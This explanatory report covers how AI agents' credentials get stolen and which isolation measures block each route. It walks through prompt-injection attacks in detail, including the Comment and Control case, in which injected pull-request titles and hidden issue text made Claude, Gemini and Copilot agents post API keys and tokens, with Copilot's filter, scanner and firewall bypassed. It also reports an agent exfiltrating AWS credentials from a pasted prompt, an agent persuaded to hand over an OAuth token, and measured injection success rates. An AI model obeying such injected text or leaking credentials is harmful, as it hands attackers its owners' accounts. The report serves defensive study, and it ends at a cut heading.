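# How AI agents' credentials are stolen, and which isolation measures stop each route

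## Agents, credentials and the boundaries between them

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it read data, run commands and call services. Most services require callers to prove their identity with a credential, such as an API key, a token, a password, a private key or a session cookie. An agent that fixes software or answers email therefore needs credentials. It also reads web pages, emails and bug reports written by strangers, and it often runs strangers' code on the same machine that holds the credentials. Anyone who can influence that text or code may be able to steal the credentials. Isolation measures limit which files, memory and network addresses the agent's code can reach, and some keep the credentials off the agent's machine altogether.

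### The agent loop

An agent's model only takes in and produces text. A separate program, the harness, opens files and sends requests. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent that runs on a programmer's own computer. The harness assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final answer or a request for a tool call, such as listing the files in a folder. The harness carries out any tool call, adds the output to the end of the prompt and sends the whole prompt back. This repeats until the model returns a reply without a tool call, which can take hundreds of rounds for a single user request.

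The growing prompt matters for security because anything a tool returns, such as a file or a web page, is added to the same prompt as the user's request, and the model processes all of it at the next step. The interface that Codex uses labels messages with roles (system, developer, user, assistant) to indicate how much weight each should have, but the labels only guide the model, and nothing outside the model enforces them.

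Commands and code that the model writes usually run in a sandbox, an environment that limits access to files and the network. The sandbox may not cover every tool the agent uses. In Codex, it applies to the built-in tool for running shell commands, but Bolin notes that it doesn't cover tools from MCP servers, which have to supply their own safeguards. An MCP server is a program that offers tools to a model through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting models to outside data and services. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* warns more broadly that attackers can exploit even a well-trained model if the harness is badly configured, a tool has too much power or the environment is exposed.

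The agent has to prove its identity at several points in this loop. When the harness queries the model, it normally sends an authorisation header, a line in the web request that carries the credential for the model service. Tools that access a calendar or a database need credentials for those. Commands inside the sandbox may also need credentials, for example to download private code from a server.

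### Kinds of credential

A small software company might run an agent to fix bugs. The agent reads reports in the company's issue tracker, looks up error logs in cloud storage, edits and tests the code, and sends the fix to a code server. It occasionally checks a supplier's web dashboard, which was built for people and has no API. The agent needs five credentials for this work, each of a different kind.

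The harness uses an API key to call the model. The key is a long random string that the model company issues to a customer's account, and the harness attaches it to each request. API keys tend to stay valid for a long time. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, warns that its version, the access key, does not expire, and tells customers to have a process for managing such keys.

The agent accesses the issue tracker through OAuth, a standard for giving a program limited access to somebody's account without sharing the password. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) lists the problems with sharing passwords. Programs stored them in readable form and got more access than they needed, and the owner could not cut off one program without cutting off all of them. Under OAuth, the owner approves the program, which then receives an access token, a string that represents a specific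 scope (say, reading tickets and commenting on them) and lifetime. When the access token expires, the program can get a new one by sending a refresh token to the authorisation server. The refresh token is never sent to the tracker. It is more useful to a thief than an access token because it can be used to get new access tokens long after the first one expires, though some authorisation servers also require the program to identify itself before they accept it.

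The error logs are in cloud storage, and the agent accesses them through a cloud role. According to AWS's *IAM roles*, a role is an identity with permissions but no password or permanent key. Software assumes the role and receives temporary credentials for a session of up to twelve hours. On a cloud machine, the software typically gets them from the cloud metadata service, an address inside the machine that returns the role's credentials on request. AWS's *Temporary security credentials in IAM* states that all applications running on the machine can use them. For an agent, that includes any code it has just downloaded, unless something blocks access.

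The agent uses an SSH key to send the fix to the code server. SSH is a protocol for connecting to remote machines over an encrypted link, and its keys come in pairs. The server keeps the public key, while the agent's machine stores the private key in a file and uses it to sign a message at each login, so the private key is never sent over the network.

The supplier's dashboard is designed for a person using a browser. After a login, the site sets a session cookie, a random string that the browser sends back with every request to keep the user logged in. Anyone who sends that cookie can act as the logged-in user, usually without entering the password or the code from a phone again.

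How easily a thief can use these credentials depends largely on whether they are bearer credentials. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework: Bearer Token Usage* (Jones and Hardt, 2012) defines a bearer token as one that anybody who has it can use without proving possession of a cryptographic key. API keys and session cookies normally work the same way. A thief can copy a token while the original keeps working, so the owner has no missing object to notice. The copy works from the attacker's own computer until it expires or somebody revokes it, so a longer lifetime gives the attacker more time to use it. The sample token in the specification expires after one hour, whereas an AWS access key works until someone disables it.

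An SSH key is not a bearer credential in this strict sense, because the client must produce a new signature for each connection. Software signs its requests to AWS similarly. Signing protects against an eavesdropper on the connection, but much less against an attacker who can read the private key file and so produce signatures too. A passphrase on the file helps only if the agent's machine doesn't also store the passphrase, and an unattended agent generally needs it stored somewhere.

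### Why an agent differs from an ordinary program

Ordinary software has held secrets for decades. A billing program with a key to a payment service does the few things its programmer wrote it to do. A customer can type anything into the address field and, barring a bug, the program will store it as an address.

An agent has no such fixed list of steps. The model chooses each action based on the text in its prompt, and outsiders can write some of that text. Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions, either given directly or hidden in content it reads. GitHub's *Under the hood*, which describes the security design for agents that run inside GitHub's automation service, starts from this difference. By default, all components of an ordinary automation job on that service share one zone of trust, so each can reach the same secrets and the same network. That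 is fine for a script, which does the same thing on every run. But GitHub assumes that an agent will try to read and write things it shouldn't, and will abuse the channels it legitimately has.

Secrets also spread further in an agent system. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2026) points out that a conventional application confines a secret to a secrets manager and a few trusted programs. An agent system keeps conversation histories, logs, stored memories and error messages, and a key that enters the prompt even once can end up in any of them. The paper's authors work for Corvic AI, which makes a credential vault for this problem, but the observation doesn't depend on their product.

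Ordinary programs also have injection flaws, and attackers have slipped commands into database queries for years. Programmers can reliably prevent this by sending the command and the user's data separately, so that the database never treats the data as a command. Nobody has an equally reliable defence for language models, which take in instructions and data as one stream of text. Developers train models to recognise injected instructions and monitor for attacks. Anthropic does both, but tells customers that its combined safeguards do not guarantee protection.

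### Theft and misuse

Theft means that an attacker obtains a credential's value and can use it elsewhere. For example, an attacker files a bug report containing a hidden instruction, and the bug-fixing agent follows it and copies its issue-tracker token into a public comment. The attacker can then use the token from another computer, free of the limits the company placed on the agent. Exfiltration means moving data to a place where the attacker can read it, as the agent did by posting the comment.

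Misuse means that an attacker gets the agent to use its own authority, without obtaining the credential itself. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that searches a user's inbox and finds an email containing an instruction to forward the last ten messages to an outside address. If the model complies, the attacker gets the messages even though the mailbox credential hasn't been exposed.

Theft usually gives the attacker more than misuse does. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*, about the company's hosted agent service, notes that an attacker with tokens from the sandbox could start new sessions without the original restrictions and give them work. Misuse is limited to what the agent's own tools and permissions allow, but it is harder to prevent through isolation. Engineers can stop an agent from leaking a credential by putting the credential where the agent cannot read it, but the agent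 must still be able to use it to do its job. So an agent that holds no secret can still carry out a destructive operation that it has permission to perform, as Kenney and colleagues observe. GitHub gives a milder example, in which an agent floods a project's maintainers with pointless issues.

Computer scientists knew about this problem long before language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a compiler, a program that translates source code, which had permission to write usage statistics into a system folder. A user told it to write debugging output to the billing file in that folder, and the compiler overwrote the billing records. Hardy traced the fault to the compiler having authority from both the user and the system, with no way to keep the two apart. A confused deputy is a program tricked into using its authority for someone who lacks that authority. An agent that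 acts with its owner's credentials on a prompt partly written by a stranger fits this description well.

The standard advice for limiting such damage is to give every program and user only the privileges their job requires. Saltzer and Schroeder (1975) called this least privilege in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. If the bug-fixing agent's tracker token allows only reading and commenting, neither a thief nor an agent following an injected instruction can use it to delete a project.

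### Processes, containers and other boundaries

A process is a running program and the memory it is using. The harness is a process, and so is each command it starts. The operating system normally prevents one process from accessing another's memory, with exceptions that debugging tools rely on. Environment variables are settings stored as named text values, and by design a process ordinarily passes a copy of them to every process it starts. Developers often put API keys in environment variables because it is easy. In GitHub's automation service, tokens and keys are stored by default in environment variables and configuration files that all processes on the machine can read.

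The kernel is the core of the operating system. It controls memory, disks and network connections, and a process has to go through it to open a file or send data. The kernel therefore enforces most of the software boundaries on a machine, and a flaw in it can undo them all at once.

A container is a group of processes to which the kernel gives a separate view of the machine, typically with its own files and network. All the containers on a machine share its kernel. A virtual machine is a simulated computer. Saltzer and Schroeder described how one computer could simulate several, none able to detect the others. A modern virtual machine has its own kernel, and software called the hypervisor separates it from the host, the real machine underneath. A microVM is a small virtual machine that has only the parts it needs.

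A proxy is a program that relays network traffic between two other programs. If all traffic leaving the sandbox must pass through a proxy, the operator can use it to restrict which addresses the agent may contact and what it may send. These restrictions are called egress control. A proxy can also act as a credential broker by holding the real credential and adding it to approved requests after they leave the sandbox.

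These boundaries do little to protect a credential that is on the same side as the untrusted code. Anthropic's hosted agent service originally ran the harness and the sandbox in one container, so model-generated code ran alongside the credentials. To steal them, an injected instruction only had to get the model to read its own environment. Anthropic later moved the harness out of the container and put the tokens where the sandbox couldn't access them.

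### Four routes to a credential

Prompt injection uses text that the agent reads to make the model reveal a credential or use one on the attacker's behalf. A malicious dependency is a software package, add-on or tool server containing hostile code, which can read credentials without manipulating the model once the agent installs or runs it. Programs hold credentials in memory in usable form while working with them, so an attacker who can read that memory, or a saved copy of it, can extract them. A container escape gives code inside a container access to the host, where it may find the credentials of the host and of every other container on the machine.

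## Listing an agent's credentials and everything that can read them

Each of the four routes ends at a place that holds a credential or a service that will issue one. A defender therefore starts by listing every credential the agent can use. The list should record where each credential is held, which processes and people can read it, what it permits, how long it lasts and how to revoke it.

Kenney and colleagues recommend a similar inventory, which covers each credential's owner, provider, authentication type, scopes, expiry date and replacement method. It has no entry for who can read the credential's value, presumably because they wrote it for a system in which the agent never holds a credential. Most agents do hold credentials, so an inventory for them must also list the readers. The questions in Help Net Security's *29 million leaked secrets in 2025* cover only who created an identity,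 what it can access and when it expires. The article claims that most organisations can't answer even these questions for their agents, but it cites no survey.

### An agent in a build system

The bug-fixing agent had one credential of each common kind. An agent that maintains a repository in an automated build system has a more awkward set. A repository contains a project's code and the record of its past versions, which a program called git keeps. A build system runs jobs, such as testing the code or publishing a release, on a schedule or whenever someone changes the repository.

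Suppose a company runs such an agent as a nightly job on rented cloud machines. The agent updates old packages, runs the tests, fixes whatever broke and proposes the changes to the company's programmers. The harness reads the model API key from an environment variable. A checkout step downloads the repository from GitHub and leaves a GitHub token in git's configuration so later git commands can log in. The tests need a database, so the job writes the database password to a .env file, a plain text file of settings that programs load when they start. The machine also has a cloud role that lets it read and save files in the company's cloud storage.

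The fifth credential is a package-publishing token that belongs to a separate release job in the same project. The job uses it to upload new versions of the company's software to a public registry, where customers download them.

| Credential | Where the value is | What can read it | What it permits | Lifetime | How to revoke it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model API key | Environment variable | The harness and the processes it starts; build-system administrators | Model calls at the company's expense | No expiry date | Delete the key in the model company's settings |
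| GitHub token | Git's configuration, in the project folder | Any process under the job's user account; anyone with a copy of the folder | Reading and changing this repository | Until the job ends | End the job |
| Database password | .env file, in the project folder | Any process under the job's user account; anyone with a copy of the folder | Reading and changing the test database | Until someone changes it | Change it in the database |
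| Cloud role | No stored value; the metadata service issues temporary credentials | Any process that can reach the service's address | Reading and saving files in cloud storage | Hours, with new credentials on request | Detach the role and deny access to sessions it has already issued |
| Package-publishing token | The build system's secret store, which passes it to the release job | The release job's processes, including project scripts; build-system administrators | Publishing new versions to customers | Months | Revoke it at the registry |

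A program running in the agent's job under the same user account can get the first four credentials without breaking through any boundary. That program could be a package the agent downloaded a minute earlier.

### Where the values are

Developers sometimes put a credential straight into the prompt. Auth0's *Want AI Agents That Don't Spill Secrets?* describes a common way this happens. A developer gives the model a tool for sending notifications, makes the notification service's key an input the model must supply, and writes the key into the standing instructions so that the model can supply it. A curious user can then ask the model for the key, as can an attacker through an injected instruction. Ignore files, which tell a coding agent not to open certain files, don't prevent this because the developer's own code has already put the key in the prompt. Auth0 sells identity software, but anyone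 can check this by looking at what the harness sends.

The repository agent's prompt contains no credentials at the start of the night. If a test fails and the agent prints the .env file to find out why, the database password becomes part of the prompt and may also remain in the saved conversation.

Processes normally inherit environment variables, so the tests and the installation scripts of the packages they use all get a copy of the model key. Starting the tests without the key in their environment is not enough if they run under the harness's user account. Linux also presents each process's starting environment as a file, and the tests may be able to read the key from the harness's file. Kenney and colleagues could open their own process's file inside the sandbox they tested, although it held no secret.

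Ordinary files hold many more copies. GitGuardian, a company that sells tools for finding leaked secrets, lists .env files, the AWS credentials folder and command history among the places where secrets are usually found on machines that run agents. For *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026), it analysed data that attackers had taken from 6,943 machines through malicious software packages. It found 33,185 different secrets, at least 3,760 of which still worked, and each working secret appeared in about eight places on the same machine. About 59% of the machines were build runners, which run a build system's jobs. The sample isn't random, because every machine had installed a malicious package, but the machines do resemble the one the repository agent works on.

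Git's configuration is easy to overlook because the checkout step fills it in automatically. Palo Alto Networks' *ArtiPACKED* showed in 2024 that GitHub's standard checkout step wrote the job's token into the local git folder by default, and that such tokens were appearing in build artifacts, the files a job saves for people or other jobs to download. A job that saves its whole project folder also saves the hidden git folder. GitHub's *Checkout v6* puts the token in a separate file in the runner's temporary folder, which keeps it out of such artifacts. But Git commands still log in without extra setup, so processes in the job can still reach the token. The example project uses an older version of the step, which puts the token in the project folder.

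Logs are a risk because many people may be able to read them, including strangers if the project is public. Build systems often blank out secrets registered with them, but they can't do this for a password that was never registered as a secret or that a program has printed in an altered form.

Tool servers need credentials for the services they connect to, and setup guides often tell developers to paste the credentials into a configuration file. GitGuardian found 24,008 different secrets in MCP configuration files on public GitHub and confirmed that 2,117 of them were valid.

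The agent's own settings can also hold credentials. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks before it runs a new command. According to Lakera, if the user chooses to allow the command permanently, Claude Code saves the exact command in a settings file, including any password it contains. Cybernews' *AI agents are leaking their owners’ secrets on GitHub* reports that the security company Apiiro found 2,539 secrets in public copies of this file. Lakera looked for the file in about 46,500 packages on npm, a public registry of JavaScript code. According to TechTalks' *Claude Code is leaking API keys into public package registries* (2026), 428 packages contained it, 30 of which exposed live credentials.

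Anthropic's Boris Cherny replied that when Claude Code creates the file, it tells git to ignore it, so people must have added these copies by hand. Apiiro had already pointed out in its report that the ignore rule isn't copied to other computers with the project. It also found that Claude had co-authored the relevant commit, or saved change, in 539 of 1,105 affected repositories. Secret scanners often miss these leaks because they look for the distinctive formats of keys, and a password inside a command can be an ordinary word.

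Finally, any program that uses a credential has a copy in its memory, even if nobody ever wrote it to a file.

### How the metadata service hands out credentials

The cloud role differs because it has no stored value to find. An administrator attaches the role to a machine, and software on that machine sends an ordinary web request to the metadata service, at a fixed address that works only from inside the machine. The service returns an access key, a matching secret key, a session token and an expiry time. The software uses the keys and token to sign its requests to the cloud provider, and requests a new set before the old one expires.

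The metadata service doesn't require a password and accepts any request that comes from the machine. AWS has a newer version in which the caller must first request a short-lived token and then present it. This helps against an attacker who can only trick a program into fetching a web address, but not against code running on the machine, which can make both requests.

The credentials also work from other machines unless the company has added rules to prevent it. An attacker who can run code on the machine can also keep requesting new ones. The inventory should therefore list which processes can reach the address that issues them. Whether a process in a container can reach it depends on how the operator has configured the network.

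### From one copy to a theft

Kenney and colleagues divide credential exposure into five stages. The database password can illustrate them:

1. **Introduction.** A reusable secret enters a prompt, a source file, a tool definition or a server's settings. Here, a programmer pastes the password into a request for help with a failing test.
2. **Propagation.** The system copies it into the conversation history, logs or generated code.
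3. **Trigger.** Something calls for the secret to be disclosed or misused. This can be an injected instruction or a malicious tool response, but an ordinary mistake by the model is enough.
4. **Execution.** The service accepts the credential and allows whatever it permits, such as deleting the test data.
5. **Persistence.** The credential goes on working outside the agent and the session it came from, because nobody has changed the password.

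The paper argues that defenders can remove the first two stages by design if no reusable credential ever enters the prompt or the environment where the agent's code runs. This does not fix the last two stages, because misuse remains possible and a long-lived token is still dangerous if it leaks from somewhere else.

The chain is an analytical model, and not every theft follows it. A malicious package can read the model key from its environment variable without the key having spread. The propagation stage is still useful for an inventory, which needs to list the copies of a credential as well as its original location. Deleting the programmer's message would leave the password in the log and in any file the agent had generated from it.

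### Accidental leaks in agent skills

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, measured how often this copying happens by accident. A skill is an add-on for an agent, typically a written task description with scripts for carrying it out. The researchers randomly sampled 17,022 skills, a tenth of those on the SkillsMP marketplace. They used keyword searches and code analysis to narrow the sample to 3,156 candidates, then ran these in containers with fake credentials. Each fake carried a unique marker, so they could trace any leak to its source.

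Every candidate skill ran three times on its advertised task and three times on material containing an injected instruction. Three reviewers then examined the 1,427 skills that had behaved suspiciously. They judged that 907 were using credentials legitimately and that 520, or 3.1% of the original sample, were leaking them. Of the leaking skills, 437 were carelessly written and 83 were malicious.

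The careless skills contained 1,371 issues, of which 1,007 (73.5%) came from printing sensitive information, mostly in debug output. Programmers often print a script's variables while testing it and forget to remove the line. This may do little harm in an ordinary program, where the text appears on the programmer's own screen, but an agent's harness adds the printed text to the prompt, as it does with any tool output. One skill for Google's office software printed both its access token and its refresh token. Anyone who could question the model could then ask for the tokens, and an attacker could also request them through an injected instruction.

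The researchers also found credentials written directly into the code or documentation of 107 other skills. Another 77 passed credentials insecurely, for example in a command, where other processes on the machine can often read them. One wrote a private signing key to a temporary folder that every user can read on most Unix systems.

The paper classifies 283 of the 520 skills as leaking in at least two of the three ordinary runs. The other 237 leaked in at most one ordinary run, and also when they met an injected instruction. The paper's statement that 466 skills leaked during normal execution therefore overstates how readily they did so. The 3.1% figure may be too low, because the search could miss credentials with unusual names and the code analysis didn't follow a secret from one variable to another. All the skills came from one marketplace, so the share may differ elsewhere. The printing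 problem would still occur in other marketplaces, because it comes from the way harnesses work.

### What is already exposed

Many credentials are in public code before any attacker touches an agent. GitGuardian counted 28,649,024 new secrets in public GitHub commits in 2025, 34% more than in 2024. The number of public commits grew faster, by 43%. The vendor used its own detectors, and its count includes strings that may never have worked or may no longer work.

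GitGuardian also found secrets in 3.2% of commits co-authored by Claude Code, against 1.5% of all public commits. The gap had closed by December. The company suggests that better models or better working habits may explain the change, but its data can't distinguish between the two.

Leaked credentials often keep working for years. GitGuardian retested secrets that it had confirmed as valid in 2022, and 64% still worked in January 2026. Cybernews' *Public GitHub code reveals a major issue* reports that Truffle Security, another vendor, found 543,699 working credentials in a large public collection of GitHub code, with a median exposure of more than two years.

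GitGuardian has also tested how well an agent finds such secrets, using a version of ARTEX without a secret scanner. Help Net Security's *ARTEX goes from pentesting tool to attacker staple in three months* (2026) describes ARTEX as an open-source framework for testing a system's defences by attacking it. The operator sets a goal, and AI agents plan and carry out the steps. GitGuardian's researchers planted nine credentials across the configuration files, past commits and side branches of a simulated repository.

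The agent found eight of the nine in every run in which it investigated, according to GitGuardian's account in Help Net Security's *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets*. It began searching within 6 to 13 seconds, even when the prompt asked only for a general security assessment. This too is a vendor's result, and the account doesn't give the number of runs, the name of the model, or how often the agent didn't investigate. Still, the agent needed only git and a standard text-search tool, both of which the repository agent has.

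The model in the test refused to use the credentials it found. But in a case Microsoft disclosed in November 2026, an attacker's ARTEX agent found a leaked secret on public GitHub, logged in with it and began taking data from a cloud vault five minutes after the search started.

### What inventories usually miss

Deleted keys are often still in git's history. When a programmer removes a key from a file, git records a new version without it and keeps the old one. One of GitGuardian's nine test credentials was an AWS key that the next commit had removed, and the agent recovered it anyway. Coding agents that try to clean up make the same mistake as people, deleting the key from the file but leaving it in the history. Attackers can find where to look by searching for commit messages about removing secrets. GitGuardian cites one such search, by the security firm CYPFER, that returned about 124,000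 results.

The repository agent may start with only the latest version of the code, but its GitHub token lets it fetch every branch and past commit, so an inventory should cover those too. When an old key is found, the owner should revoke it before cleaning the history, because other people may have copies. Chen and colleagues found that credentials developers had removed from the original repositories survived in more than 50 independent copies.

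Identities that software obtains on request are also easy to miss. A scan of the agent's disk would find the database password and the GitHub token but not the cloud role. Some build systems can issue a job with a signed statement of its identity, which the job exchanges for temporary cloud credentials. This avoids storing a permanent key, but code in the job may be able to make the same exchange. The defender has to search for stored credentials and also check, from inside the job, which of the services that issue these identities respond.

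An inventory of the agent's job alone would leave out the package-publishing token, which the release job receives instead. But if the release job downloads and runs an artifact that the agent's job saved, any hostile code in the artifact can reach the token. The same can happen if the agent adds hostile code to a release script and a programmer approves the change without noticing, or if both jobs use one machine and the agent's job leaves hostile code on it. The token's entry in the inventory therefore needs to name every file and machine that the two jobs share.

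## Theft through prompt injection

The agent can already read most of the places in the inventory, so an attacker who uses prompt injection doesn't have to break into them. The attacker only has to get the agent to read one and pass on what it finds.

Theft through prompt injection takes four steps, all of which must succeed. The attacker's text enters the prompt, the model acts on it, a tool reads a credential, and an output channel carries the credential somewhere the attacker can see it.

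The repository agent runs on a schedule, so a stranger can't start it, but strangers write the release notes it reads for the packages it updates. They can also write instruction files that a package installs. A release note could tell the agent to include the machine's settings in its next proposed change. This theft takes four steps. First, the harness has to add the note to the prompt. The operator can limit which outside text the agent reads, but an agent that updates packages needs to know what has changed in them. Second, the model has to obey the note, which developers can make unlikely but not impossible. Third, a tool has to read the GitHub token and the database password from the project folder, which it can't do if the operator has moved them elsewhere. Fourth, the attacker has to read the proposed change, as anyone can in a public project. To prevent this, the operator has to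 restrict what the agent publishes as well as where the sandbox can send data.

### Comment and Control

In April 2026 the security engineer Aonan Guan, working with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University, disclosed an attack that completed all four steps against agents from three vendors. He named it Comment and Control, after the "command and control" servers that attackers use to direct hijacked machines. This attack needs no such server, because the attacker sends the instructions and receives the credentials through GitHub. ThreatCluster's *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft Claude Code Gemini Cli Github* (2026) reproduces Guan's own account.

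The three agents run in GitHub Actions, GitHub's automation service. Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review checks proposed changes to a project (pull requests) for security flaws. Google's Gemini CLI Action responds to bug reports and requests, which GitHub calls issues. GitHub's Copilot Agent writes code to resolve issues. All three read text from outsiders and can run commands on a machine that holds the project's credentials.

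Claude Code Security Review copied the title of each pull request straight into its prompt. Researchers put instructions in a title, and the agent posted the project's Anthropic API key and GitHub token in a comment, as if they were a security finding. Gemini CLI Action published the project's Gemini API key in a comment after reading an issue and follow-up comments.

The Copilot result is more worrying, because the researchers got past three protections that GitHub had added outside the model. GitHub removed sensitive variables from the environment of the agent's commands, scanned the agent's changes for secrets, and blocked traffic to unapproved addresses. The environment filter covered only the commands, while the harness and an MCP server on the same machine kept their credentials where the commands could read them. The scanner looked for the usual formats of GitHub tokens and missed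 an encoded copy. The firewall had to allow GitHub because the agent publishes its work there, so four credentials, including a GitHub token and a Copilot API token, left in an ordinary pull request.

The attacks on the Claude and Gemini agents needed no action from the victim, because an attacker could start the job by opening a pull request or writing a comment. For Copilot, a maintainer had to assign the issue to the agent. The researchers hid their instructions in a part of the issue that GitHub's page doesn't display, so the maintainer would have seen only a harmless request.

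Some projects that use these agents are not exposed, because GitHub by default withholds secrets from jobs started by pull requests from forks, the copies of a project that outsiders work in. But a review agent needs a key to call its model, so projects have a reason to choose a trigger that supplies secrets even for pull requests from forks.

All three vendors confirmed the findings. Anthropic rated the flaw 9.4 out of 10 for severity, paid the researchers $100, blocked the one command they had used and expanded its security documentation. It also said that the tool "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection". Google paid $1,337. GitHub first closed the report as a known issue that it couldn't reproduce, then reopened it when Guan sent more evidence, and paid $500. GitHub called the exposure a limitation of its current design.

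These fixes left the credentials where they were. Google added warnings to the system prompt but left the Gemini agent's tools unchanged, according to SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*. Guan told SecurityWeek that the attack on Anthropic's agent should still work in principle with different text, though he had not tried to fully bypass the fix. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* reports that none of the companies published an advisory or an entry in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, so people running older versions may not know about the problem.

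GitHub's March security roadmap included narrower access to secrets and an egress firewall, according to Techzine's *AI agents on GitHub leak API keys via prompt injection*. Narrower access would help because an agent can't leak a secret its job never receives. An egress firewall would do little against an attack that sends everything through GitHub.

### How common the weakness is

Guan's group then searched for the same weakness automatically. In *Comment and Control*, Fendley, Liu and colleagues (2026) call a GitHub workflow (an automated process) hijackable if an attacker's text reaches the prompt, credentials are accessible while the agent runs, and the agent can read and disclose them. Their tool examined 112,568 workflows from 55,684 active repositories and identified 4,174 as hijackable. The researchers tested private copies containing fake secrets, so they didn't touch the real projects.

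That is 3.7% of the workflows, but the researchers did not limit the sample to workflows with agents, so the share among those that use agents is probably higher. The affected workflows rely on 15 reusable components, so fixing one component could protect many projects.

The paper also compares defences across nine combinations of agent and model, all using models from 2025. The tool needed an average of 1.0 to 2.3 attempts to get past the model and the warnings in its prompt, and 2.3 to 6.0 to get past the restrictions in the agent's code as well. Two older attack methods succeeded only against the one agent that lacked strong restrictions of this kind. Limits on tools and commands therefore help, but Fendley and colleagues found that partial ones fail in predictable ways. A list of permitted commands may include one that can do the same damage as a forbidden one, and an environment filter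 may protect only some processes.

*GitInject* (2026), another set of tests on agents in build systems, includes an attack that applies directly to the repository agent. In this attack, a code-review agent built on Codex disclosed the GitHub token that the checkout step had saved in the project folder. A single setting stops the checkout step from saving the token, so the agent has no saved token to read. The repository agent's operator could use this setting and have a separate step submit the changes after the agent finishes. In the same tests, similar requests placed in issues failed against a Claude agent and a Gemini agent, so success depends on the model and on where the text appears.

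Attackers are already trying this, but not yet on a large scale. Researchers at the security company Radware and the Technion, an Israeli university, searched GitHub for hidden text addressed to AI agents. HeadTopics' *GitHubに「人には見えない隠し文字」 小型AIの操作狙うものも……1億4500万件を調査* reports that they found 2,281 cases in issues, pull requests and comments. Most were harmless notes from development teams to their own agents. Only 43 were attacks on other people's agents, and 44% of those were attempts to steal credentials. The researchers replayed the attacks on five models. Four never followed the hidden instructions, but GPT-5.6 Luna did in 8 of the 43 attacks. It is a small, fast model of the kind that projects tend to choose for sorting large numbers of issues.

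### When the user pastes in the instruction

In February 2026 a researcher at Anthropic tested whether an attacker could steal credentials through an employee. The researcher emailed a colleague a prompt and asked them to run it, and the colleague pasted it into Claude Code. The prompt looked like routine setup work, but one step told Claude to read the file where AWS's tools store credentials and send the contents to an outside address. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that Claude completed the theft in 24 of 25 runs.

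Twenty-five runs of a single prompt can't establish a general success rate, but they show that the model's training did almost nothing to stop this prompt. This is because defences in the model try to detect text that works against what the user wants. When a web page tells an agent to send off a password, that instruction conflicts with the user's request, and a classifier can learn to detect the conflict. Here the instruction came from the user, so there was no such conflict. Anthropic remarks that a human contractor would have done the same with that script.

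A file boundary that kept the agent out of the credentials folder would have stopped the theft regardless of who wrote the instruction, and so would egress control that blocked the request to an unknown address. Egress control is more useful here than against Comment and Control because the data went to the attacker's own server. Even so, attackers can sometimes get data out through an approved domain.

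After the exercise, the team shared the working prompt on Slack. Somebody pointed out that some of the company's agents read Slack, so the team added a canary string, a unique marker that would show if an agent had picked up the prompt.

Researchers at Okta, which sells identity software, tested what happens when an attacker takes over the Telegram account through which a user gives an agent orders. They gave OpenClaw, an open-source agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, full access to a computer, including its password store, and then played the attacker. After they persuaded the agent that the user understood the risks, it sent them an OAuth token in a screenshot, according to IT Brew's *How Okta exposed open source AI agents’ security flaws*. Okta's Jeremy Kirk said such attacks take long and patient work. He advised limiting what the agent can access, because the model's own guardrails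 aren't reliable protection.

### Measured success rates

Developers have begun to publish how often injections succeed. Anthropic reports that a single attempt against Claude Opus 4.7 succeeds about 0.1% of the time, and that an attacker who adapts to failures succeeds 5–6% of the time within 100 attempts. Both rates come from a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan.

Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes Claude Opus 5's results on a newer test. Anthropic developed the test with Gray Swan and the British and American governments' AI testing institutes, according to TechFeed. Claude models had almost stopped failing the earlier benchmark, so the new test replaced it, and results from the two aren't directly comparable. Older figures come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* and from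 VentureBeat.

| Model | Test | One attempt | Repeated attempts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan, strong attacks | 4.7% | 33.6% in 10; 63% in 100 | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, no added safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% in 200 | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Gray Swan, earlier benchmark | 0.1% | 5–6% in 100 | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Newer benchmark | 0.5% | 5.5% in 15 | Schneier on Security |
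| Claude Opus 5 | Newer benchmark | 0.2% | 2.0% in 15 | Schneier on Security |
| Muse Spark | Newer benchmark | Not given | 16.5% in 15 | Schneier on Security |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Newer benchmark | Not given | 20.0% in 15 | Schneier on Security |

Even a success rate of 0.1% is a risk, because an attacker can try many times. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, the probability that at least one of *n* succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. At 0.1% per attempt, the probability of at least one success in 1,000 attempts is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%.

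Real attempts aren't fully independent. At 4.7% per attempt, the formula predicts that attackers would beat Opus 4.5 38% of the time within 10 attempts and 99% within 100, but the measured rate for 100 attempts was only 63%. This is probably because some test scenarios are easy to attack and others are very hard, so repeated attempts at the hard ones add little. The formula probably fits better when an attacker spreads 1,000 attempts over many different agents.

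Attack success rates depend as much on the setting as on the model, so an operator can't apply one benchmark's rate to a different agent. VentureBeat reports that Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, despite its poor results in a graphical interface. It also reports that an adaptive attacker succeeded against Opus 4.8 in 7.03% of single attempts on coding tasks, or 2.09% with added safeguards. Both rates are more than four times the 0.5% in the table.

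The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that Opus 5 did best in the browser, where no attack succeeded in 129 scenarios. Even if those scenarios were a random sample, the result would be consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 2.3%. A benchmark of hidden instructions in outside content also wouldn't cover a prompt like the one the Anthropic employee pasted in.

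### Instructions, ignore files, approvals and filters

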